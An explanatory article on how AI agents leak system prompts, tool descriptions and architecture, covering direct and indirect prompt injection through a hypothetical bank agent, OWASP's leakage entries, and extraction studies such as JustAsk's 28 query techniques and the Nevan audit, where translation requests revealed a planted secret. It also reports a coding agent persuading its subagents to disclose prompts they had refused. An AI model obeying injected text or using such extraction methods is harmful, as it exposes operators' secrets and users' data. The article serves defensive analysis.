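# Disclosure of system prompts, tools and architecture by AI agents, and its use in later attacks

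## What an agent can reveal about itself

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. The developer writes a system prompt, which sets out the agent's job and limits, and supplies a description of each tool with its name, purpose and parameters. Users do not normally see this text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool calls and contains the permissions, approvals and filters.

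Disclosure is any release of information about an agent's instructions, tools or architecture, whether intentional, accidental or caused by an attack. Extraction is disclosure that an attacker causes by querying the agent. A competitor can use some of this information to copy a product. The security concern is that it also helps an attacker plan further attacks.

A hypothetical bank runs a support agent with three tools: `lookup_account` returns a customer's balance and recent transactions, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. The system prompt gives the agent a name, tells it to be polite, allows it to refund up to $50 without human approval, and ends by telling it to keep all of these instructions confidential.

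### How the context is put together

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between one call and the next. The harness therefore sends it the whole working text each time, and this text is the agent's context. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, write the assembly as a series of concatenations, where the double bar means that one text follows directly after another:

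$$p_{\text{system}} = p_{\text{meta}} \,\|\, d_{\text{tool}}$$

$$p_{\text{exec}} = p_{\text{system}} \,\|\, p_{\text{user}} \,\|\, p_{\text{assistant}} \,\|\, p_{\text{contextual}}$$

$d_{\text{tool}}$ is the tool descriptions, and $p_{\text{meta}}$ is the rest of the system prompt, which covers role, style, rules and facts about the environment. In coding agents, those facts can include the operating system, file paths and the name of the underlying model. $p_{\text{user}}$ is the user's input, $p_{\text{assistant}}$ is the model's earlier output, and $p_{\text{contextual}}$ contains conversation history, retrieved documents and tool results. Whenever a tool returns a result $r_{\text{tool}}$, the harness appends it to $p_{\text{contextual}}$ and calls the model again.

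Suppose a customer writes to tell the bank that a shop has charged her card twice. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and her message. The model outputs a structured request for `lookup_account` with her account number, and the harness runs it and adds the transactions to the context. On the next call the model outputs a request for `issue_refund`, and on the call after that it outputs a reply to the customer. By then the context holds the system prompt, all the tool descriptions, her account record and the refund receipt, and the model can copy any of it into its output.

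### The instruction hierarchy and prompt injection

The harness labels each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions with no architectural separation behind them. The model processes everything as one stream of tokens (word fragments) and has to infer which parts carry authority. It has no equivalent of the separate field where the bank's payment system can keep a customer's free-text note without ever executing it.

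Developers try to make up for this with the instruction hierarchy, in which a system instruction should outrank a user's, and a user's should outrank anything in a web page, document or tool result. Rank matters only when instructions conflict, so developers train the model on examples of such conflicts. Wallace and colleagues formalised the hierarchy in 2024 and showed that this training makes models more robust. Serpa and colleagues, reviewing that work, stress that models have to learn to follow the hierarchy and can fail to do so under attacks the training did not anticipate. They also cite later research by Ye and colleagues, which traces failures to role confusion, where models infer a text's source from how it sounds, whatever its label. A model may then give a tool result written like a system prompt the same weight as a real system prompt.

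The bank's confidentiality instruction is part of the same stream of text, and it works only as long as the model ranks it above a request to reveal the rest. External enforcement relies instead on ordinary software outside the model. If the bank's refund service rejects every automatic payment above $50, the limit holds whatever the model outputs, even if the whole system prompt is public.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the formal definition that Serpa and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the system prompt sets an original task $t_o$, and the injection succeeds if the model completes some other task $t_i$ instead. The other task need not be harmful. For example, an injection succeeds if a user tells a model that should be summarising a book to write a cheesecake recipe instead, and it does.

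An attacker can type an instruction into the conversation, which is direct prompt injection, or plant it in content that the agent will later read, which is indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker could send one of the bank's customers a few cents with an instruction in the payment's reference field. The next time that customer asks about her account, `lookup_account` returns the reference along with the other data, and the instruction enters the context even though the attacker never opened the chat. Only the channel matters, so a request disguised as a story or a translation exercise is still direct if it arrives through the chat.

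A successful injection can change what the agent does or make it disclose privileged text. Such disclosure is common enough that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, gives system prompt leakage its own entry.

### What the bank's agent could give away

The table sets out what an attacker might learn from the bank's agent. The details are invented.

| What leaks | In the bank's agent | What an attacker could do with it |
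|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A key for the email provider, which a developer pasted into the system prompt | Use the email service directly, without going through the agent |
| Business rules | Refunds of up to $50 need no human approval | Keep every false claim just under the limit |
| Tool names and parameters | `issue_refund` takes an account number, an amount and a reason code | Ask for one exact call with valid values instead of guessing |
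| Links to other agents | Disputed charges go to a fraud agent at an internal address | Contact that agent directly, or plant text in a case that the support agent will pass on |
| Defence rules | A list of topics and phrasings that the agent must refuse | Word a request so that it avoids the list |

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of prompts they had extracted from commercial applications. They found most of the categories above, along with private documents and developers' own names, phone numbers and home addresses. The developer of a popular travel-planning application had put the key for a mapping service in the system prompt, so leaking the prompt also leaked the key.

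An attacker can use a working credential as soon as it leaks, and Yang and colleagues treat access secrets as the most severe category. The other items in the table help an attacker only if the agent, or a system behind it, then accepts a request it should refuse. Yang and colleagues argue that leaked workflow details widen the attack surface and that leaked defence rules let attackers tailor their attempts. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on earlier reports of such attacks. The researchers counted what leaked but did not measure how much it helped attackers.

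Cline, a coding agent that Xie and colleagues examined, shows how much a parameter can matter. Its tool for running commands has a parameter called `requires_approval`, which the model should set to true for consequential operations such as installing or deleting software. When the user has switched on automatic approval, the harness uses that value to decide whether to ask for consent. Anyone who has read the tool description knows that, in this mode, a command can run without the user being asked if the model sets the value to false.

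### Routes of disclosure

The simplest way for an agent to reveal information about itself is to answer a question. Much of this is harmless and useful, as when a support agent tells customers that it handles refunds. Attackers extract information through the same channel. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has access only to the application's public interface but can send unlimited queries, including repeats.

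An agent can also reveal information from error messages. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting agents to tools, client software should pass tool execution errors, which can include business logic errors, to the model so that it can correct itself. If the bank's refund service returns an error that includes the $50 limit, the limit enters the model's context even if nobody wrote it in the system prompt, and the model may well repeat it to the customer.

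An agent can also leak information through the arguments of its tool calls. The model writes these arguments from its context, and some tools send them outside the system, as with the body of an email, a web search query or the address of a page to fetch. An attacker who gets a bank's agent to put its instructions into an email doesn't need a reply in the chat, and a filter that checks only the chat will miss the leak. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show tool inputs to the user before the call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The specification only recommends this, and with a customer-service agent, the user who would see the inputs may be the attacker.

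Other disclosure is deliberate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed, lets an agent use tools from many servers without custom code for each, so the agent's software must be able to find out what each server offers. In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, a server with tools must answer a listing request with the tools available to the requesting client. Each entry has a name, a description and a parameter schema. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) adds a request that every server must support. It returns the server's protocol versions, its capabilities and any natural-language guidance the developer has written for the model on using the server.

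The server may list different tools depending on the caller's authorization, so a caller whose credentials cover only balance enquiries could receive a list without `issue_refund`. In the bank's case, the caller is the bank's own harness. A customer in the chat window cannot send the listing request and can reach the result only through the model. But if the bank leaves the server open to the internet without authentication, anyone can request the list and get it without prompt injection.

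The July release also opened a smaller channel for disclosure. HTTP requests must now carry the method and tool name in their headers so that gateways can route traffic without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any intermediary that handles those headers can see which tools an agent is calling.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, reveals less. It standardises how one agent, the client, delegates work to another. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the client gets no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It gets an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and authentication method. The card is deliberately public, at a fixed path on the agent's domain, so that new clients can discover the agent. The bank's card might advertise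 a skill called "refunds", with sample requests, without mentioning `issue_refund` or its parameters.

A carelessly written card can still reveal too much. A2A's *Agent Discovery*, a page of the project's documentation, lists the addresses of internal agents and descriptions of sensitive skills among the things that need protection, and strongly discourages plaintext secrets in a card. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes one remedy, an extended card with more detail that the server gives only to authenticated callers. A proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would go further and let operators choose which parts of a signed card to reveal.

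A card can also be used to attack the client that fetches it. Ghumare points out that the card goes into the client model's context, so a hostile card can deliver an indirect prompt injection. He advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

The last route bypasses the model, so training the model in the instruction hierarchy can't close it. Many coding agents run partly on the user's machine, in an editor or a terminal. If the harness builds the context there, the system prompt and tool descriptions must either ship with the software or pass through the user's machine on their way to the model. A user with ordinary technical skill can then read them by opening the package or inspecting the traffic. A vendor can prevent this by keeping the text on its own servers and adding it to the context there, but the user can still see whatever the local part of the harness needs to run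 the tools.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

Security writers may call an attacker who has collected all this "white-box". The term has an older meaning in machine learning research, where a white-box attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would shift the output, and use them to search for an effective input. Application-level white-box knowledge covers the prompt, the tools and the architecture, but not the weights or gradients.

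Threat models in the literature do not always distinguish between these. Yang and colleagues call their attacker black-box because the attacker knows neither the system prompt nor the model's internals. The attacker in Xie and colleagues also lacks access to model parameters, but begins by stealing the prompt. If the theft succeeds, the attacker has application-level white-box knowledge but remains black-box with respect to the weights. Conversely, if the bank had built its agent on a model with freely downloadable weights, anyone could compute gradients on that model without knowing the $50 rule.

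An attacker who knows an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions can rehearse an attack without having the model's weights. For example, the attacker can build a copy of a bank's agent with dummy tools, call the same commercial model through its public interface, and try one approach after another without the failed attempts appearing in the bank's logs.

Follow-on exploitation is an attack that uses disclosed information, for instance to misuse a tool or steal data. It is hard to establish because an attack that comes after a disclosure may not depend on it. Anyone could guess that a bank's support agent can issue refunds, and ask for one. The useful measure is uplift, which is the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal) with the disclosed information minus the rate without it, other things equal. If 30 attempts in 100 succeed with the bank's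 tool list and 25 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is five percentage points, and most of the weakness existed before the disclosure.

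## The argument over whether secrecy protects an agent

The hypothetical bank ended its agent's system prompt with an instruction to keep the text confidential. Security specialists disagree about how much that secrecy protects the agent. Some hold that a properly built agent is just as secure after its prompt leaks, so developers should not rely on hiding it. Others answer that attackers study an application before attacking it, and that an agent that reveals its rules and tools makes their work easier.

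### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case against relying on secrecy goes back to military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system should not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation given in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "The enemy knows the system", according to the online encyclopedia Knowino's article *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

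A cipher can meet this requirement because it has a separate secret, the key. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the correspondents can choose a new key and keep the same design. The enemy then has to search for the new key, and a modern key of 128 random bits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values.

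Part of the bank's agent fits this description well. The refund service accepts requests only from software that holds an access token, and its code rejects automatic payments above $50. Because the token serves as the key, the bank could let anyone read the code, and it could replace a leaked token in minutes.

System prompt instructions make poor secret keys. For example, an instruction might tell the agent never to discuss another customer's account. This defence is part of the text the attacker wants to read. Because it is an ordinary English sentence, an attacker can guess it or deduce it from the agent's refusals. Every customer's session uses the same sentence, so an attacker who extracts it from one account can use it against all the others. Changing the wording doesn't help much, because the new version has to express the same policy.

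If a system prompt is treated as part of the system, its instructions should work equally well against someone who has read them. No developer can currently guarantee this, because the model has to infer which text has authority and sometimes gets it wrong.

A leaked prompt can still harm a developer who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle requires designers to assume that the enemy knows how a system works, and an agent that depends on attackers not having read its instructions fails to meet that requirement. Disclosure may do real damage until the developer moves those defences into ordinary software. The principle doesn't require developers to publish everything, so they may still choose to keep the instructions private.

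### OWASP's case against relying on secrecy

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its 2025 list of ten leading risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), applies similar reasoning. OWASP states that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. They should therefore keep credentials and connection strings (the text software uses to find and log in to a database) out of it.

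If a leaked prompt contains a password, OWASP holds that the developer made the important mistake earlier, by storing the password where the model could repeat it. If the prompt lists user roles and their permissions, OWASP accepts that the list may help an attacker, but sees the fundamental risk in an application design that leaves authorisation to the model.

Suppose the bank's prompt tells the agent to show an account only to its owner, but `lookup_account` returns any account whose number the model supplies. An attacker who has never seen the prompt can get someone else's account by asking in enough different ways. If the tool checks each account number against the customer's login, reading the prompt doesn't give an attacker access to anyone's account.

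OWASP adds that hiding the text achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds. An attacker could find the bank's refund limit this way. Suppose the attacker knows only that the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. If a claim for $500 goes to a human reviewer, the limit must be lower, so the attacker tries $250 next. Each claim roughly halves the range, so ten claims are always enough to find the limit.

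OWASP gives no figures for how often attackers succeed in reconstructing the rules without the prompt's text. It mostly cites leaked prompts and collections of them, which are evidence only that people can extract the text.

OWASP therefore recommends that developers move sensitive data into systems that the model does not access directly, and use external systems to detect harmful content. Developers can train a model not to reveal its prompt, but OWASP warns that this is no guarantee and prefers an independent check on the output. Deterministic, auditable software should handle authorisation and the separation of privileges. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with the fewest privileges its task requires. The bank could give `lookup_account` to one agent and `issue_refund` to another. An instruction planted in a transaction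 record would then reach an agent that cannot pay anyone directly.

One of OWASP's own examples fits its argument poorly. In it, a banking chatbot's prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day and the total loan amount to $10,000, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn these limits could exceed them. They could do so only if no software outside the model enforced the limits, and then a customer who had never seen the prompt might exceed them too.

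An attacker who knows an enforced limit can stay below it. A fraudster who knows the bank's rule can file false claims for $49 each, and the refund service will pay them all without human review because each one complies with the rule. External enforcement of the $50 limit doesn't prevent this, so the bank would need another control, such as a cap on refunds per customer per month. OWASP's argument is therefore very strong for credentials and access checks, but weaker for thresholds, which protect the bank better when fraudsters don't know them. Even a threshold stays secret only until someone files the ten claims needed to find it.

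### What changed in the 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the application-security vendor Invicti, explains that the new edition replaced System Prompt Leakage with a broader entry called Hidden Context Exposure. Hidden context is everything in the model's context that the end user does not see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, developer instructions and any policy text that the application retrieves.

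OWASP's design advice is unchanged, but its description of the harm has shifted. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP tells practitioners to assume that hidden context is "discoverable" and to treat none of it as secret. In the 2025 edition, OWASP wrote that disclosure of the prompt was not itself the real risk. By Invicti's account, the new entry treats exposure as something that amplifies other risks, since leaked rules help an attacker target a prompt injection more precisely and leaked tool descriptions reveal more targets. The possible severity ranges from informational to critical.

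SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the new category, includes a case missing from the 2025 entry, in which an attacker extracts the names and parameters of an agent's tools. The attacker obtains no credentials and bypasses no policy outright, but now has specific targets for later injections. SecureFlag advises developers to give the model only the tools and parameters that each task needs, and to keep authorisation requirements and hints about roles out of the tool descriptions. This advice suggests that disclosing such details can do harm.

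Another of SecureFlag's cases is closer to OWASP's older argument. A support chatbot's prompt routes customers with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium agent. An attacker extracts the code, poses as a premium customer and gets service he has not paid for. The attack can work only if the application accepts what a customer types about his tier. If the harness reads the tier from the customer's account after login, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the code.

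The entry also fell from seventh place to eighth, but this is weak evidence about the value of secrecy, because neither of the ranking's two inputs measures how much a disclosure helped an attacker. OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a community vote and one quarter to a record of incidents. Invicti reports that the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The counts can also mislead about whole categories, such as prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP kept it first, reasoning that heavy investment in defences keeps many successful attacks out of the public record.

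### Disclosure as reconnaissance

The opposing case is based on how attackers prepare. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes "AI reconnaissance", a stage before any obvious attack in which the attacker asks what an assistant can do, which tools it uses, what roles exist and which requests it will refuse. An ordinary customer might ask any one of these questions, but together the answers can let the attacker tailor an attack to that application.

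Meiri leads a research group at Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, and bases the account on work with more than 170 deployed assistants. An assistant might resist a direct request for sensitive information and still describe its tools and limits. The account is useful evidence that assistants give such details away, but it does not show how much the details help attackers, because Meiri does not compare attacks made with and without them. Akamai also has a commercial interest in the threat, as the same article announces an upcoming product feature that detects reconnaissance.

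Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Just Ask* that a leaked prompt can show which instructions take priority, what exceptions exist and what triggers a refusal. In their example, a model gives detailed answers once the user has established an "educational context", so an attacker who learns of the exception can claim to be asking for educational reasons. They also extracted prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a comparable rule. It permitted help with authorised security testing and with capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking exercises, but excluded destructive techniques, denial-of-service attacks and supply-chain compromise. Someone who wants help breaking into a server could learn from this rule to claim that the owner has authorised a test.

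OWASP's remedy is harder to apply to such rules. A developer can move a password out of the prompt and into the harness, but an exception for authorised testing requires judging what a user is doing and why, which no simple program can do. A separate filter that could do this would probably be another language model with its own written rules, which attackers could also study.

Reading an exception also helps an attacker more when it is hard to guess. People often claim educational purposes to chatbots without having read a prompt. But if the bank's agent skipped an identity check for customers who said they were writing from a hospital, few attackers would guess that, and disclosure would help them much more. The bank should remove such an exception whether or not the prompt is secret, but until somebody notices it, only secrecy protects the bank.

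### How many attempts secrecy costs an attacker

A simple calculation can show when secrecy could matter. Suppose an attack on the bank's agent can work only if the attacker names the right internal tool, and 20 names are equally likely. An attempt with the right name works 40% of the time.

If the attacker knows the name, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time. If the name is secret, the attacker also has to pick it correctly:

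$$\frac{1}{20} \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

One attempt then succeeds only 2% of the time, so the uplift is 38 percentage points.

Now let the attacker make 100 independent attempts and spread them evenly over the 20 names. Five of them use the right name, and the attacker gets nothing only if all five fail:

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 = 1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

An attacker who knows the name can use it in all 100 attempts, so the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.6^{100}$, which is effectively 100%. Keeping the name secret cuts the chance of success by a factor of 20 on a single attempt, but by about eight percentage points over 100 attempts.

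| Attempts | At least one success, name secret | At least one success, name known | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 38 |
| 5 | 10% | 92% | 82 |
| 20 | 40% | over 99.9% | 60 |
| 100 | 92% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 200 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | under 1 |

The difference peaks at about 83 percentage points after six attempts. By then the informed attacker has very probably succeeded, while the uninformed one has tried only six of the 20 names. The informed attacker needs 2.5 attempts on average for a first success, compared with 40.5 for an attacker who has to work through the list repeatedly.

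Secrecy therefore matters most where attempts are few, costly or monitored. If the bank locks an account after five suspicious requests, the attacker has a 10% chance without the name and a 92% chance with it. But an attacker who opens 20 accounts has 100 attempts again, and so a 92% chance even without the name. The lock helps against this attacker only if the bank can tell that the same person controls the accounts.

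The case for secrecy looks strongest for indirect prompt injection. An attacker who plants an instruction in a payment reference has to pay for each attempt, may wait weeks for the victim to open the chat, and doesn't see the agent's reply, so trying 20 possible tool names would be slow and conspicuous. However, the attacker can first open an ordinary account and ask the same agent about its tools. If it answers, the attacker can use the right name in the first planted instruction.

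The result also depends on the assumptions, and two of them make secrecy look more effective than it is. Real tool names are not equally likely, since anyone guessing would try `issue_refund` early. An attacker also may not need the name, because the model is meant to turn a plain request for a refund into the right tool call.

Whether attempts are independent also matters. Suppose the right name either always works on the agent or never does, with a 40% chance that it always works. Repeating a failed attempt then doesn't help, so the informed attacker's chance stays at 40% however many attempts there are. The uninformed attacker reaches the same 40% after trying each name once.

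Making a model more robust can make secrecy more valuable against a persistent attacker. Suppose the bank improves the model until an attempt with the right name works only 1% of the time. After 100 attempts, an attacker who knows the name has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who doesn't has about a 5% chance. The difference at 100 attempts grows from eight points to 58, because five tries with the right name are no longer enough. Knowing the name stops mattering only when external enforcement reduces the 1% to zero.

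The calculation also does not account for attackers using the full prompt to rehearse on a copy of the agent. Disclosure may therefore raise the 40% as well as reduce the number of guesses needed, and limits on live attempts do less to stop an attacker who has rehearsed.

### Publishing prompts

Some vendors have published system prompts voluntarily. The main argument for this is accountability. A system prompt can instruct a chatbot to favour a political position or to avoid criticising its owner, and users who see only the answers may never find out. Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes the vendor missed.

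Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude web and mobile apps in its release notes in August 2024. xAI put the prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and readers could see the deletion in the published files. Without the files, outsiders would have had to extract the prompt or take the company's word for what it had changed.

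A published prompt is only the vendor's statement of which prompt it uses, and the live prompt may differ. An employee who altered the live prompt without permission, for example, would have no reason to update the public copy. Outside auditors can check for differences by extracting the live prompt with the same techniques attackers use and comparing it with the published one.

Publication can also be partial. When Anthropic published the prompt for Claude 4 in May 2025, it left out the descriptions of tools such as web search. The remaining text may cover most of what the public wants to know about a chatbot that mostly answers questions, but it covers much less for an agent. Someone who read Cline's general instructions without its tool descriptions would not learn that the model itself sets the `requires_approval` value, which both an independent security researcher and an attacker would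 want to know. Refusal rules pose the same difficulty, because the public also has good reason to examine the exceptions that Zheng and colleagues warn about.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to withhold prompts. Zheng and colleagues note that companies put considerable engineering effort into these instructions and treat them as proprietary secrets. Kerckhoffs's principle does not address this concern, because it is about security. External enforcement offers no protection either, because a competitor who reads a prompt can copy it without any further attack.

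Trade secret law gives companies another reason to keep prompts secret. In the United States and the European Union, information counts as a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company that publishes a prompt gives up that protection. A confidentiality instruction that barely slows an attacker might still help a company show that it took such a step.

The value of the text to a competitor is less clear. Developers write a prompt for a particular model and set of tools, and a competitor who copies it still has to build the software around it. Withholding the prompt also works poorly for agents that run on the user's machine. Zheng and colleagues compared one of their Claude Code extractions with text that others had recovered by decompiling the installed package, and the two closely matched in meaning. A competitor could have obtained the text the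 same way, without querying the agent.

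## Experiments on extracting hidden instructions and preventing it

Keeping instructions secret can protect an agent only if they are hard to extract. Researchers have tried to measure how hard this is by querying models in bulk and scoring the answers. Scoring is the hard part because an outsider who extracts a plausible system prompt from a commercial model usually has no original to compare it with. Reported success rates therefore depend heavily on what each team counts as a success.

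Early extraction methods used fixed queries. Raccoon, a benchmark from 2024, replays handwritten requests. PLeak, from the same year, optimises queries on a substitute model before sending them to the target. More recent attacks use an AI agent that reads each answer before choosing the next query.

### How JustAsk chooses its queries

Zheng and colleagues released JustAsk, an attack of this newer kind, in January 2026 and revised it in June. It gives a coding agent a fixed set of 28 techniques, called skills. Fourteen fit into a single message, such as asking the target to reflect on its guidelines, requesting them in a particular file format, asking for a translation, or posing as an auditor. The other fourteen take several messages. In one, the agent starts with a small, harmless question and asks for slightly more each time. In another, it gets help with an unrelated task before asking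 about the target's instructions.

Some skills use unusual formats that the target's safety training may not have covered. Others exploit a conflict within that training, since a model trained to be helpful tends to answer a polite question that seems legitimate.

To choose a skill $s$, the agent calculates an upper confidence bound for each one and takes the highest:

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

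Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the skill's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The constant $c$, set to $\sqrt{2}$, controls how strongly the rule favours skills the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. A skill that succeeded once in four tries scores $0.25 + 1.07 = 1.32$. A skill that failed in its only try scores $0 + 2.15 = 2.15$, so the agent tries it again, because one failure is little evidence against it.

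The system adapts its choice of skills to each target but does not change the skills themselves, although Zheng and colleagues call it "self-evolving". The adaptation is also limited, because each target gets only 20 attempts, fewer than the number of skills, and in the published pseudocode a run ends at the first success. Until then every skill's success rate is zero, so the rule picks whichever skill the agent has tried least. The success rates can guide the choice only in runs that continue after a success, as some runs in the published logs do.

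The rule was seldom needed in the main experiment, because 33 of the 41 models tested gave an answer that counted as an extraction after a single request to describe themselves. The other eight, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took several messages.

A separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, with a known prompt, measured what the skills added. After three attempts, an agent that simply asked for the prompt scored 0.801 for similarity to the original, while JustAsk scored 0.756. Simple requests did not improve with more attempts, but JustAsk reached 0.889 after ten. An agent that picked skills at random reached 0.867, so most of the gain from further attempts came from varying the approach.

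### Why agreement is not accuracy

JustAsk reports extracting the system prompts of all 41 models. Zheng and colleagues had no original prompt to compare against for most of the models, so they checked whether each model's answers agreed with one another.

They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If one answer has the list $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and another has $y_1, y_2, \dots$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two lists, treated as vectors:

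$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The consistency score averages two such comparisons, one between answers to the same skill and one between answers to different skills. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction.

The lowest-scoring model got 0.715, so every model passed the 0.7 threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, 73.2% would have passed, and at 0.85 only 46.3%. The researchers chose 0.7 after examining the scores of successful and failed attempts, so the 100% figure depends partly on that choice.

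By their own grading, only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, representing a single model, xAI's Grok. Another 29% were "strong semantic", with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were "weak semantic", meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest.

Almost any commercial chatbot can produce such a description without a system prompt, because its developer trained it to behave that way. Its descriptions will also be much the same each time, so they will score well on consistency. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that when no original is available, the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

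Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on which skill the agent used, yet it scored 0.770 and counted as extracted. Zheng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to training data that contained other models' output. If they are right, at least this part of the answers came from training, not from a hidden prompt.

### Whether there was a prompt to extract

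Zheng and colleagues accessed the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one programming interface (API). A developer who calls a model this way normally writes the system prompt. If the developer sends none, the model may receive no hidden instructions, or only a short default that the provider adds. The researchers do not show that most of the 41 models had a hidden prompt.

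In two of the hardest cases, the responses don't show whether the model had a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. If nobody had supplied a system prompt, that answer was correct. GPT-5.2-codex resisted for 11 messages, in a sequence that ended with a request for a complete template, presented as a fictional example. Zheng and colleagues take this template to mirror the real prompt, but a capable model can write a realistic system prompt for an imaginary assistant whether or not it has received one itself.

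A control experiment could settle much of this. Twenty-nine of the models were open-weight models or community fine-tunes. A researcher could run many of them locally with an empty system prompt and question them in the same way. If their answers still scored above 0.7, researchers could not use the score to distinguish an extracted prompt from a model's general description of itself.

### Checks against known prompts

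The evidence is better when the extracted prompt can be compared with an original. The prompt JustAsk extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published, and it reproduced markup tags and product details that would be hard to guess. This suggests that a model accessed through an API can come with hidden text.

Zheng and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and true similarity in tests where they had written the prompts themselves. Every model in those tests had a prompt, so the correlation cannot show how a model without one would score on consistency.

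Another of their checks is weak. They report that 91% of the extracted prompts contained explicit priority rules, as the published account of the instruction hierarchy would predict, but their full results list a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. Models trained on the hierarchy might also describe it even if their prompts don't mention it.

The most detailed case is Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Its main agent delegates work to subagents, each with its own system prompt. The researchers said they wanted to compare these prompts and first asked the main agent for its own, which it disclosed immediately. The subagents refused when the main agent forwarded the request. The researchers then told the main agent to use an extraction strategy, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts.

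The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens. They showed that the subagent for exploring files must not create, change or delete them, and that the subagent for running commands has detailed rules for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. An attacker who wants to change a file could learn from this which subagent to target. The text extracted for the exploring subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the copy in the installed package, so the content was real. If a vendor keeps subagents' prompts on its own servers, the same method could reveal text that users cannot otherwise read.

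Zheng and colleagues also tried JustAsk on five deployed assistants, with up to 15 attempts each. The average similarity was 0.703, ranging from 0.621 for Cursor's command-line agent to 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which scored 0.671, are open source, so the researchers could compare the extracted text with the actual prompts. They report similarity scores for three closed products (Cursor, Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI) but do not explain what original text they used. The Gemini result is good evidence that JustAsk extracted much of the prompt. The scores near 0.65 are harder to interpret, because a vague summary of a coding assistant's job would also resemble its prompt to some degree.

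### Nevan and the planted secret

Serpa and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in an audit they call Nevan. They gave every model the same short system prompt, which contained a random string of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact string appeared in an answer.

A model can't produce such a string by describing itself or by guessing. With 62 possible characters in each position, there are about $4.8 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings. The researchers also knew that every target contained something to extract, because they had put it there.

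The attacker was a coding agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. It reached the targets through a local server, which reported each success but hid the string so that the agent could not carry the answer from one model to another. The researchers took their targets from a 6 October 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's catalogue, which contained 363 models after they removed duplicates.

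The agent recovered the string from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 50 answered without revealing it. The other 17 could not be tested, for instance because they had been withdrawn or produced only audio. Excluding those 17 raises the share to 86%.

Serpa and colleagues later added four newly released models, bringing the total to 300 successful attacks. Of these, 170 used a language other than English, most often by asking for a translation or paraphrase, and 119 used French. The system prompt had explicitly forbidden revealing the code through translation. Many models therefore failed to apply a rule that described the attack.

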